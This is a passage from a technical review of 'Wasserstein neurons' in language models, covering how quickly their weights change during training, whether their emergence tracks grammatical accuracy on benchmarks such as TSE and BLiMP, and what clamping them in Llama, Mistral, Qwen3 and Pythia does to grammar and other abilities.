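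The derivation assumes that the gradients are mostly noise and that later normalisation cancels any change in the vector's length. Ordinary transformers do not exactly satisfy the second assumption, but Kosson and colleagues found that speeds in GPT-2 were often close to the prediction. In an image model with layer normalisation, they found that neurons within the same layer turned at clearly different speeds, probably because part of a neuron's gradient can point along its own weight vector, which strengthens or weakens the effect of weight decay.

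Neurons that turn equally fast at each step can differ greatly in how far they have turned after 10,000 steps, depending on whether their turns add up or cancel. Kong and colleagues measure this net turn, so their result does not contradict this analysis.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, compared specialised neurons with random ones in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on programming code. The specialised neurons were the 5 per cent that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python language. In layer 12, their weights moved almost exactly as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, and the largest difference across 24 comparisons was 1.4 per cent.

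Several differences could reconcile this with the Pythia result. Wilam chose neurons by their responses rather than by WD, and measured the distance that the weights moved rather than the angle. If specialised neurons have longer weight vectors, they can move as far as other neurons and still turn less. The first checkpoint also comes after 4.19 billion tokens, the equivalent of step 2,000 in Pythia, so the comparison would miss a fast start before then. The model already had well-defined groups of responsive neurons by that checkpoint. The comparison does show that, at least in this layer, not every kind of specialised neuron keeps moving at a markedly different pace from other neurons.

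OpenCoder's learning rate was constant for nearly the whole run, which helps to separate the slowing of the weights from the effect of the schedule. Wilam compared the movement of the layer's MLP weights with a random walk whose steps were the same size. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 0.65 times as far as the random walk early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, so weights can slow down without a fall in the learning rate. The matrices also grew by more than 80 per cent. For a small update of fixed size, that growth alone would reduce D by about 70 per cent.

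### Why might Wasserstein neurons start faster?

One possible reason that specialised neurons learn faster is that they receive larger gradients. *Angles Don't Lie* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning in language models, argues that neurons that activate more often receive more gradient contributions and so become better trained. Neurons that get ahead early can also extend their lead. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026), small networks learned simple mathematical functions. The neurons developed much alike when the target was linear, but when it was made of quadratic terms, about 500 of them pulled far ahead, with pre-activations that varied orders of magnitude more than those of the rest.

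The difference arises because the gradient for a linear target initially pulls every neuron equally towards the useful direction, while the gradient for a quadratic target pulls harder on neurons that already point partly that way. If two neurons start with components of 0.01 and 0.02 along that direction and both components grow fiftyfold, the gap between them widens from 0.01 to 0.5. If something similar happens in Pythia, the random initial weights partly determine which neurons end up with high WD. Researchers could test this using the weights at step 0.

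Adam makes the simple version of this explanation less plausible, because it largely cancels differences in gradient size. To produce larger steps, the gradients of Wasserstein neurons would have to be more consistent, or change in size faster than Adam's running averages can follow. Kosson and colleagues' modified optimisers could be used to test the role of update size, since they make every neuron turn by the same amount per step on average. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained about as well with this constraint as without it. If Wasserstein neurons in such a model still turned further than other neurons over 10,000 steps, larger individual steps could not be the reason.

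Other optimisers may give a different pattern. Muon, a newer method that adjusts the update to a weight matrix as a whole, still moves some neurons more than others, and *NorMuon* (2025) adds a correction that evens out these differences. According to *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026), the neurons that Muon moves most lie in directions where the loss curves more sharply. A long step in such a direction can overshoot, so a large weight change doesn't always mean a neuron has learned more.

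Another possible explanation is the frequency of function words. Several of the Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues examined separate words such as *for* and *the*, which appear in every batch. These neurons' gradients should therefore be more consistent from step to step, so Adam would change their weights faster. Once a neuron separates the words well, its remaining gradients would mostly cancel and its weights would change more slowly. This would explain both the faster early change and the later slowdown, but the evidence is indirect.

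*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that language models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones across the whole frequency range. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* that the embeddings of frequent words and function words approach their final arrangement sooner than those of other words in two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. However, an embedding changes through the gradient only when its token appears in the batch, while an MLP neuron receives gradients from nearly every token, so the link between frequency and learning speed may be much weaker for neurons.

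Neurons that matter most for rare words seem to develop later. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, found that a small group in the last MLP layer of Pythia models gradually gained outsized influence on rare tokens, with the clearest differences late in training. But they measured influence on the loss rather than how fast the neurons learned, and the neurons' depth could also explain the delay. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports heavier-tailed weight statistics for such neurons than for random ones, but these statistics don't measure how fast the weights changed.

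Wilam's results are some evidence against frequency as an explanation. Among 162 Python elements, the more frequent ones did not keep more of their responsive neurons from one checkpoint to the next. The median rank correlation between frequency and retention was −0.07 over the first 84 billion tokens, compared with +0.54 in an earlier pilot with 30 elements. These results concern how quickly a group's membership changes, so they do not establish how quickly the weights change.

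A causal test would change the frequency of function words and retrain the model. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained models on English altered in this way. The models learned grammar best when function words were frequent enough to be reliable but varied enough to be informative about sentence structure. Measuring D in models like these would show whether the neurons that separate function words develop later when those words are rarer.

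The fast start could also be due to the neurons' position in the network. The second MLP block is close to the embeddings, and in Pythia 12B the similarities between word embeddings match human similarity ratings almost as well by step 10,000 as they do at the end of training. Neurons that receive useful inputs this early can learn to separate them early and then need to change less. If so, Wasserstein neurons in deeper layers should start and settle later. Kong and colleagues measured weight change only in the second block, so the layers have yet to be compared.

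## Does their emergence track grammatical accuracy?

In the Pythia models, grammatical accuracy rises over training together with the Wasserstein distance (WD) of the neurons that end up most irregular. This is limited evidence of a connection, because many of a language model's abilities improve steeply at first and then level off. The published WD measurements are also too far apart in training to show whether the neurons or grammatical accuracy changed first.

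### The correlation between WD and accuracy

Kong and colleagues compared the WD of the Wasserstein neurons they had traced with the model's accuracy on TSE at the same checkpoints. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient in the text.

The group contains the same neurons at every checkpoint, so changes in membership can't explain the rise. But selecting neurons by their final WD almost guarantees a rising curve, and a model is almost certain to get better at grammar over 300 billion tokens of training. Only the timing of the two rises is therefore informative.

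Kong and colleagues caution that the neurons may reflect the model's general capacity and have no special tie to syntax. They therefore ablate the neurons in finished models and at successive checkpoints.

### When does grammatical accuracy rise?

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that PolyPythias models encode linguistic information between about steps 1,000 and 10,000. They base this range mostly on probes and on general benchmarks such as science questions. Between steps 1,000 and 13,000, they ran the benchmarks only at step 3,000, so the end of the range can be dated only roughly from those scores. Accuracy on the BLiMP minimal pairs they tested, which cover gender agreement, began to improve earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000, but was still low at step 1,000.

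Subject-verb agreement also starts to improve early. Michaelov and Arnett found that models first favour the more frequent verb form, then switch to the form that agrees with the nearest noun. This switch begins before average accuracy rises. For verbs other than *be*, the plural is more frequent, so the models at first prefer *know* to *knows*. The table shows how a model would score if it followed either rule perfectly.

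| Start of sentence | Correct verb | Always *know* | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | knows | wrong | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | knows | wrong | wrong |
| The athletes near the bike | know | right | wrong |
| The athletes near the bikes | know | right | right |

Both habits score 50 per cent on these sentences, so a model could switch completely from one to the other without changing its average accuracy, even though it had begun to use the difference between singular and plural nouns. On sentences with no second noun, such as *The athlete knows*, the same switch would raise accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. A neuron that separates singular from plural nouns could therefore become useful to the model while average accuracy on the harder sentences stays the same.

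The real models switch less cleanly, and the timing varies with the verb. The stages generally come later for singular forms that take up two tokens, such as *admires*. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the model has to take two previous tokens into account for these verbs, but only one for single-token verbs.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß found in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (2024) that other grammatical phenomena have their own learning curves. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports curves for all 67 BLiMP sets in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 10 billion tokens. The model learned some sets very well but ended clearly below chance on others. On one set, which tests reflexive pronouns that come before the noun they refer to, accuracy rose early in training and then gradually declined.

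In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) followed the early stages more closely. They trained small Llama-style models for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Accuracy on 19 of the BLiMP sets averaged at least 70 per cent between steps 100 and 300. On 27 other sets, it never reached 80 per cent.

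Even within a set, accuracy rose earlier on some sentence pairs than on others. For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues took the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as *student performs* or *student perform*, and checked whether either version appeared word for word in the training text. In the five sets they analysed in detail, pairs with a match mostly reached 80 per cent accuracy 100 to 900 steps before the others. Random groups of the same sizes rarely differed by as much, so group size is unlikely to explain the lag. However, phrases that appear in the training text also tend to consist of common words, which may make those pairs easier for other reasons.

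Because TSE's vocabulary is small, many of its phrases probably appear early in Pythia's training. Accuracy on TSE may therefore rise sooner than on the same constructions with rarer words.

Timings from different training set-ups are hard to compare. Muckatira and colleagues' models had seen about 30 million tokens by step 300, an amount Pythia processes in about 14 steps. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024), Pythia-style models barely improved on most phenomena over the first 100 million tokens and then improved sharply. In PolyPythias, average agreement accuracy began to rise after roughly 540 million to 1.1 billion tokens. Batch size probably explains part of the difference between the English models, because smaller batches give a model more weight updates for the same amount of text. To compare when neurons emerge with when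 grammatical accuracy improves, researchers need to measure both in the same training run.

### Which comes first?

For Pythia and PolyPythias, the two timetables look like this:

| Measure | Models | When it rises | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement accuracy on separate sentence types (*is* and *are*) | 14M to 410M | steps 128 to 512 | 0.3 to 1.1 billion |
| Average agreement accuracy | 14M to 410M | from steps 256 to 512 | from 0.5 to 1.1 billion |
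| BLiMP gender agreement | 14M to 410M | starts between steps 100 and 1,000 | 0.2 to 2.1 billion |
| Probe scores for linguistic labels | 14M to 410M | steps 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.1 to 21 billion |
| WD of the final top 3 per cent | 1.4B | before step 5,000 | under 10.5 billion |
| WD of the final top 1 per cent | 70M to 12B | mostly before step 25,000 | under 52 billion |

Much of the gain in grammatical accuracy comes well before step 25,000, but WD may also have risen well before then, because step 25,000 is only an upper limit on when it rose. Even in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where WD was already high at step 5,000, it could have risen before or after agreement accuracy, though not tens of thousands of steps after.

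Kong and colleagues' correlation may not show whether the neurons emerge before or after grammatical accuracy improves. They measured weight change over intervals of 10,000 steps, and if they used the same spacing for the TSE comparison, the first checkpoint after the start of training would come too late to show which happened first.

Accuracy can also show improvement later than it began. Suppose the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one goes from −3 to −1 to +1 over three checkpoints. The model's preference shifts by the same amount each time, but the pair counts as correct only at the last checkpoint. WD has no such threshold, so it could seem to rise first even if it and the model's preference changed at the same time. Muckatira and colleagues also tracked this log-probability difference, and for most phenomena it rose over the same period as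 accuracy, so the threshold may not distort the dates much in models like theirs.

### Why unrelated curves correlate

Two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. For example, if someone planted a bean on the day training began and measured it at each checkpoint, its height could correlate strongly with the model's grammatical accuracy.

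| Step | Average WD | TSE accuracy | Height of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 50% | 0 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 70% | 60 cm |
| 20,000 | 0.48 | 76% | 100 cm |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 78% | 120 cm |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 79% | 130 cm |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 79% | 135 cm |

WD has a correlation of 0.996 with accuracy and 0.94 with the plant's height. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next, a common remedy for shared trends, barely helps here. All three quantities change fast early on and slowly later, so the changes in WD and in height still have a correlation of 0.92. Adding late checkpoints doesn't help either, because both curves are high and flat by then and the extra points add little information.

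*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compares language models' BLiMP accuracy with their word learning, which includes telling real words from invented ones. In models that use subword tokens, word learning correlated highly with more than half of the BLiMP phenomena. The paper attributes this to a strong entanglement between learning words and learning syntax. But it uses rank correlations, which equal 1 for any two curves that keep rising, so a shared upward trend could also produce high values. High correlations are not inevitable, however, since they were much weaker in models that read text character by character.

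Different grammatical phenomena also share a trend. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that learning on BLiMP essentially follows a single dimension. If that also holds for Pythia, a measure that correlates with one phenomenon will correlate with most of the others. The correlation with TSE then can't show which constructions the neurons help with. Exceptions, such as the set on which GPT-2 improved and then got worse, would be more useful, because few other things in the model are likely to follow the same curve.

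Changes in the network other than the emergence of Wasserstein neurons would probably also correlate with grammatical accuracy. In Muckatira and colleagues' models, two such changes occurred while accuracy was rising. A few attention heads began to attend more from the word that determines which sentence in a pair is grammatical to the earlier word it depends on, for example from a verb to its subject. The final layer's vectors for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also generally became easier to tell apart.

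### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could determine the order by finding the early checkpoints at which WD and the log-probability difference each pass the halfway point of their rise, using the ten PolyPythias runs at each model size. If WD passed its halfway point after the log-probability difference in all ten, the neurons' fully irregular distributions could not have caused most of the early gains in grammar. If WD passed it earlier, those distributions might have contributed, or they might only be an early sign of general learning. PolyPythias has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, which would limit the precision, but training small models with denser checkpoints takes little compute, since Muckatira and colleagues needed only one GPU.

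Researchers could adapt the study's random-group comparison to neurons. They would measure the lag between changes in WD and changes in grammatical accuracy for the Wasserstein neurons, then do the same for many random groups of the same size from the same layer. If the random groups had similar lags, the timing would be a property of the layer.

Another approach is to control for the model's overall loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The partial correlation between WD and accuracy, with the loss held constant, is

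r_WA·L = (r_WA − r_WL r_AL) / √((1 − r_WL²)(1 − r_AL²))

where W is WD, A is accuracy and L is the loss. Suppose that the loss has a correlation of −0.97 with WD and −0.96 with accuracy. If WD and accuracy correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation is only 0.28. The result is fragile, though. It would be 0.57 if the original correlation were 0.97, and −0.02 if it were 0.93, so a little measurement noise could change the conclusion.

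The adjustment may also remove part of a real effect, because predicting verb forms better itself lowers a model's loss. Looking at one phenomenon at a time may be more productive. Muckatira and colleagues found that the training loss fell smoothly while different phenomena improved at different checkpoints. If the WD of neurons that separate determiners from other words jumped just when determiner-noun agreement improved, the smooth fall in loss would not explain why the two changes coincided.

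A non-grammatical benchmark would provide a comparison for TSE. If WD correlated equally well with accuracy on science questions, its correlation with TSE would not be evidence of a special link to grammar. The models must be able to learn the benchmark, because a flat accuracy curve would give a low correlation whatever the neurons do. In PolyPythias, accuracy stayed at chance on four of the eight general tasks, including WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

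The smaller PolyPythias models would be especially useful for this comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues found that performance on the general tasks dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except 410 million parameters. This drop breaks the usual shared trend. If WD and TSE accuracy both held steady while the other scores fell, general performance could not explain their correlation. If TSE accuracy also fell but WD didn't, the correlation would weaken.

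Repeating the calculation with low-WD neurons would also help test whether the correlation is specific to Wasserstein neurons. Correlation ignores scale, so a group whose average WD rose only from 0.050 to 0.055 could correlate with TSE as strongly as one whose average rose from 0.05 to 0.50. But choosing neurons for low final WD favours flat curves, just as choosing them for high final WD favours rising ones, so a random group would be a fairer comparison.

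### When an internal measure fails to predict behaviour

A measure can rise with accuracy during training but still not show which of two trained models is more accurate. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes to recover a sentence's grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject, from the internal vectors of 32 finished models. They found that the share of links recovered did not predict a model's accuracy on BLiMP.

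The emergence of specialised neurons did not track grammatical accuracy. For the standard type of probe, a score 10 percentage points higher was associated with only a 1.3-point increase in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Probe scores explained about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models. For subject-verb agreement, where grammatical links ought to matter a lot, they explained less than 1 per cent, and higher scores were associated with slightly lower accuracy.

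The one exception was agreement between pronouns such as *herself* and the nouns they refer to, where two of the three types of probe explained 27 and 36 per cent of the variation. Agarwal and colleagues are wary of this result because a control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. That probe was trained to recover similarities between words regardless of context, which has nothing to do with sentence structure. With 13 phenomena and several probes, some such matches may be accidental.

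They also checked individual sentence pairs from four difficult BLiMP sets, recording whether the probe recovered the link that each pair depends on and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the sets, only one of the two happened for about 40 to 60 per cent of pairs in most models, so a correct link did little to predict a correct choice.

These results come from finished models, many of which already do well on BLiMP, so their scores varied little. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and they tested linear probes rather than neurons, so their study doesn't show that WD would fail in the same way. But the two measures have a similar weakness, because a probe can recover information the model never uses, and a neuron can separate two kinds of input without affecting the model's choice of verb.

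A comparable test for WD would hold training time and model size constant. Size needs to be controlled because larger Pythia models tend to have higher WD and are also better at many other things. Researchers could take the ten PolyPythias runs of one size at the same step and check whether the runs with higher WD also score higher on TSE. With only ten runs, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the test could miss a moderate link.

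Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy on general tasks. Tracking WD and TSE through those episodes would show whether the two still move together when training becomes unstable. But damage to the whole network could also make them move together, so researchers would still need to intervene on the neurons themselves.

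## Does the model come to depend on these neurons for grammar?

Finished models depend on Wasserstein neurons for grammar, but the extent varies between models and tests. When Kong and colleagues removed the negative pre-activations of 1 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the TSE sentence pairs fell from 84.4 to 55.2 per cent, which is close to guessing. In Pythia 1.4B, a similar ablation does more damage later in training. This is weaker evidence of growing dependence, because a model that has learned more grammar can also lose more accuracy.

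### The ablation and its two controls

In every layer, Kong and colleagues take the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance (WD) and replace each pre-activation a with

a′ = max(a, 0)

Clamping sets a neuron's negative SiLU outputs, which never fall below about −0.28, to zero and leaves positive values and all the weights unchanged. In a gated model like Llama, the SiLU output multiplies a second number, so a clamped neuron adds nothing for any token that gave it a negative value. Many of these neurons separate similar words by giving them different negative values, and clamping erases that difference.

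To measure general damage, they use perplexity on WikiText-2:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

Clamping 2 per cent of neurons was enough to double perplexity in Llama and Mistral 7B, while in Qwen3 8B it took 5 per cent. When perplexity doubles, the probability the model gives the correct token halves on (geometric) average. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons did much less damage.

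Zeroing random neurons is an incomplete control because a model that predicts ordinary text much worse may also do worse on grammar, whichever neurons caused the damage. For example, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing "grammar units" in different parts of a network with zeroing random ones. Zeroing units in the hidden state harmed performance indiscriminately, while zeroing individual neurons inside the attention and MLP blocks was more precise.

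Kong and colleagues deal with this by adding a control matched for perplexity. They clamp enough of the neurons with the lowest WD to raise perplexity as much as clamping the 1 per cent that are Wasserstein neurons. This took about 20 per cent of each layer in Qwen3 and 50 per cent in Mistral. For Llama, the paper gives 35 per cent in the text and 40 per cent in a caption, or roughly 5,000 to 5,700 neurons per layer, compared with 143 Wasserstein neurons.

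### Results in finished models

| Model | Test | Intact | 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

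Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy on TSE and BLiMP. Llama lost 85 per cent of its accuracy above that level on TSE and 12 per cent on BLiMP. With the matched control, Llama predicted ordinary text just as badly, but its grammar scores did not fall. Mistral's results were similar.

TSE accuracy can rise while perplexity gets worse. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, explain that most words can be predicted from their immediate context, so perplexity mainly reflects knowledge of common word combinations and of meaning. They cite a comparison in which a model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences.

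In Qwen3, clamping Wasserstein neurons lowered the TSE score by 6.2 points, but the matched control also lowered it by 2.4. On BLiMP, the drops were 1.9 and 1.2 points. Qwen3 may differ from the other models partly because clamping 1 per cent is a milder intervention in it, as its smaller rise in perplexity suggests. A fairer test would be to clamp enough Wasserstein neurons to double perplexity in all three models, and then compare their grammar scores.

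Kong and colleagues found that clamping Wasserstein neurons harmed Llama's predictions of determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles more than the matched control did, but not its predictions of nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Llama may still have predicted nouns worse than before, because the control is also an ablation. Both ablations raise perplexity by about the same amount, so if one does more harm to determiners, it must do less harm to something else.

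When they chose Llama's neurons by mapping difficulty instead of WD, the overall pattern was the same.

### Grammar and other abilities

The two ablations have the opposite effect on questions about science, common sense and reading. The table shows the average score on eight such benchmarks.

| Model | Intact | 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
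| Mistral 7B | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, the matched control did more harm than clamping the Wasserstein neurons on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama scored 94.6 per cent when intact, 95.4 with its Wasserstein neurons clamped and 85.3 with the matched control.

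Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs ability A more than ability B and another does the reverse. It is stronger evidence than a drop in grammar alone because the matched control did serious damage elsewhere and left TSE scores intact, which is evidence against TSE simply being a fragile test that suffers first from any serious damage.

The dissociation between grammar and other abilities is not entirely clean, because in Llama it depends on TSE. Clamping Wasserstein neurons lowered Llama's score by 3.7 points on BLiMP and by an average of 3.9 on the eight other benchmarks, including a drop of 7.2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Evidently, either these neurons also affect abilities that have little to do with grammar, or the other benchmarks depend on grammar too. The dissociation is clearest in Mistral, which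 lost 5.4 points on BLiMP and 1.0 on the others.

Qwen3 shows no double dissociation. Clamping its Wasserstein neurons reduced performance more than the matched control did on four of the eight benchmarks and less on the other four.

### Why TSE falls much further than BLiMP

Three quarters of the pairs in TSE test subject-verb agreement, and most of the sentences are difficult. By Marvin and Linzen's counts, about 96 per cent of the pairs contain a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, as in *The farmer near the parents smiles*. Only 280 of roughly 337,000 pairs are as simple as *The author laughs*. Kong and colleagues define TSE accuracy as the proportion of all pairs the model gets right, so the simple sentences hardly affect it.

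Warstadt and colleagues gave each of BLiMP's 67 sets the same number of pairs, so a large drop in accuracy on a few constructions can have little effect on the average. Clamping Llama's early layers raised BLiMP errors unevenly, with larger increases for subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (sentences that leave out a repeated word or phrase) than for determiner-noun agreement.

A model can also score near 50 per cent on TSE without guessing. A recurrent network that Marvin and Linzen tested on sentences like *The author that the ministers like laughs* scored 50 per cent overall. It was right 83 per cent of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18 per cent when the subject was plural and the other noun singular. Llama without its Wasserstein neurons may likewise have fallen back on a habit that Pythia models show early in training, either choosing the more frequent verb form or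 matching the verb to the nearest noun. Scores for the four combinations of singular and plural would show which. If the model was matching the verb to the nearest noun, it would still be distinguishing singular from plural, but its ability to find the subject would be damaged.

The pairs that test words like *ever* have a different problem, which is that the grammatical sentence (*No students have ever lived here*) starts with a different word from the ungrammatical one (*Most students have ever lived here*). Marvin and Linzen found that a model based on short word sequences got only 6 per cent of the simple pairs right, apparently because *most students* is more common than *no students*. Some Wasserstein neurons separate determiners, so clamping them could change the probabilities of *no* and *most* without affecting the model's knowledge of where *ever* can occur. This could explain part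 of the 20 per cent increase in error on these pairs when Kong and colleagues clamped only Llama's first four layers. But it can't explain most of the fall in TSE, because these pairs make up just a tenth of the collection.

TSE also uses a small set of hand-chosen verbs, which *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) argues gives an inaccurate picture of how well models generalise. When tested on more verbs, models had trouble with agreement for unlikely ones, although they produced correct forms with high probability in typical use. The 29-point drop in Llama was measured on a narrow vocabulary, so the same ablation might do more or less damage to agreement with other verbs.

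### What clamping removes

Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped 1 per cent of neurons in one group at a time. Errors rose most when they clamped the early groups, and clamping more groups together raised errors further. But an error in layer 2 passes through 30 more layers, so early layers might be sensitive to clamping any neurons. Clamping random neurons in each group would provide a baseline.

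They also clamped one layer at a time and found that grammar suffered more in layers with more negative differentiation, where both inputs in the most separated pairs have negative values. But clamping affects such pairs more than others, as three invented pairs with the same initial gap show.

| Pre-activations | Gap | After clamping | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
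| −1 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 and 3.5 | 2.5 |

Clamping a layer's neurons removes more information if the layer has many pairs of negatives, even if that information matters no more for grammar than the rest. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation "may partly reflect the mechanics of the intervention itself" and treat it as suggestive.

They partly address this with a sign-flip test, which makes a neuron's negative outputs positive instead of removing them, so that −0.2 becomes +0.2. This preserves the size of the outputs. Later layers rescale their input by its overall size, so removing outputs could disturb everything else in the vector. Flipping the signs for 2 per cent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. Removing the same neurons' positive outputs did less damage, and removing their negative outputs did less still. Replacing SiLU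 with ReLU for positive values made very little difference.

The sign of these outputs clearly affects the model's performance. But flipping an output from −0.2 to +0.2 changes it by 0.4, while setting it to zero changes it by only 0.2, so some of the extra damage from flipping may come from the larger change. The test measured perplexity, so it can't show that the negative outputs are especially important for grammar. A better control would clamp other neurons until the MLP block's output had changed by the same amount, and then compare TSE scores.

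### Ablation during training

To find out when the dependence develops, Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5 per cent of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at successive checkpoints and measured how much error rates on BLiMP and TSE rose. The rise was larger at checkpoints where the neurons' average WD was higher. They describe this relationship as strong and found little or none in the random and matched controls. They conclude that the model relies more on these neurons as the neurons mature.

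The ablation goes beyond the correlation between WD and TSE accuracy because it changes the neurons instead of only observing them. However, the damage would tend to grow during training even if the model's reliance on the neurons stayed the same. For example, if the ablation always removed half of the accuracy above chance, the drop would grow as accuracy rose.

| Checkpoint | Intact | Ablated | Increase in error | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
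|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54% | 52% | 2 points | 50% |
| Middle | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 50% |
| Late | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 50% |

WD also rises during training, so it would correlate with the increase in error here too.

The random control does little to address this problem. If clamping random neurons barely reduces accuracy, as in the finished Llama, the damage will stay near zero however much grammar the model learns. The matched control is more useful because it substantially damages the model's predictions. If any damage of that size harmed grammar once the model had learned some, the error would have grown under this control too. It did not, so the growth is specific to the Wasserstein neurons, or at least does not extend to neurons with low WD.

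Neither control shows whether the model's reliance on the neurons grew faster than its grammatical ability. To find out, researchers would need to report the share of above-chance accuracy lost at each checkpoint. That share is unreliable when the intact model is barely above chance, so they could also measure the change in the log-probability difference between the two sentences of each pair, which has no floor at 50 per cent.

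Clamping may also change a neuron's output more as training proceeds. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations are centred on 0 early in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Clamping then changes its GELU output by an average of about 0.02 per token. If the pre-activations later centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change is about 0.13, roughly seven times as much, even though both distributions are Gaussian and so have a WD of 0. Such a shift in pre-activations could contribute to the growing damage if it were larger in Wasserstein neurons than in others.

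Because the neurons are again a fixed group, if ablating them does little damage at an early checkpoint, the model could have little grammar, or its grammar could depend on other neurons. Ablating the neurons with the highest WD at that checkpoint as well would help to distinguish these possibilities.

A component's effect can reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed fixed sets of attention heads through the training of two models with 160 million parameters, using a task that involves choosing between names. One set copied names and initially made both models' answers worse, but in one model it later became useful. Measuring what a component responds to might not reveal such a reversal, which is a good reason to repeat ablations during training.

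### Intervening while the model learns

Ablating parts of a trained network shows what it depends on now, which may differ from what it depended on while learning. A structure may appear early in training and later lose its purpose, but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still causes damage. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares such a structure to a tailbone. For example, other parts of the network may have learned to cancel the structure's output, and would continue to do so after it was removed. Wasserstein neurons appear early, so this could in principle apply to them.

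Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by intervening during training. They studied BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. In ordinary training this focus appeared abruptly, and BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise soon afterwards. To test whether one depended on the other, they added a term to the training loss:

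L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss, and γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. Training discourages attention between such words when λ is positive and encourages it when λ is negative. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on them before being tested.

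| Attention to linked words | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing this attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs this attention to develop complex grammatical abilities. But the model still scored well above chance, and they accept that it eventually learned other ways to handle some of the grammar. Encouraging the attention did not raise BLiMP accuracy.

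Suppression also worsened the loss and the GLUE score, so some of the decline in grammar may come from poorer learning in general. A comparable control would penalise attention between unrelated words until the loss rose to 2.02.

The effect of suppression also depended on its timing, which a single ablation of a finished model can't reveal. Suppression for 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, although this advantage faded with longer training. When suppression lasted much longer, the attention pattern no longer appeared abruptly, even after the penalty ended. Models did worst when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, during an early transition in which the suppressed model was learning an alternative strategy.

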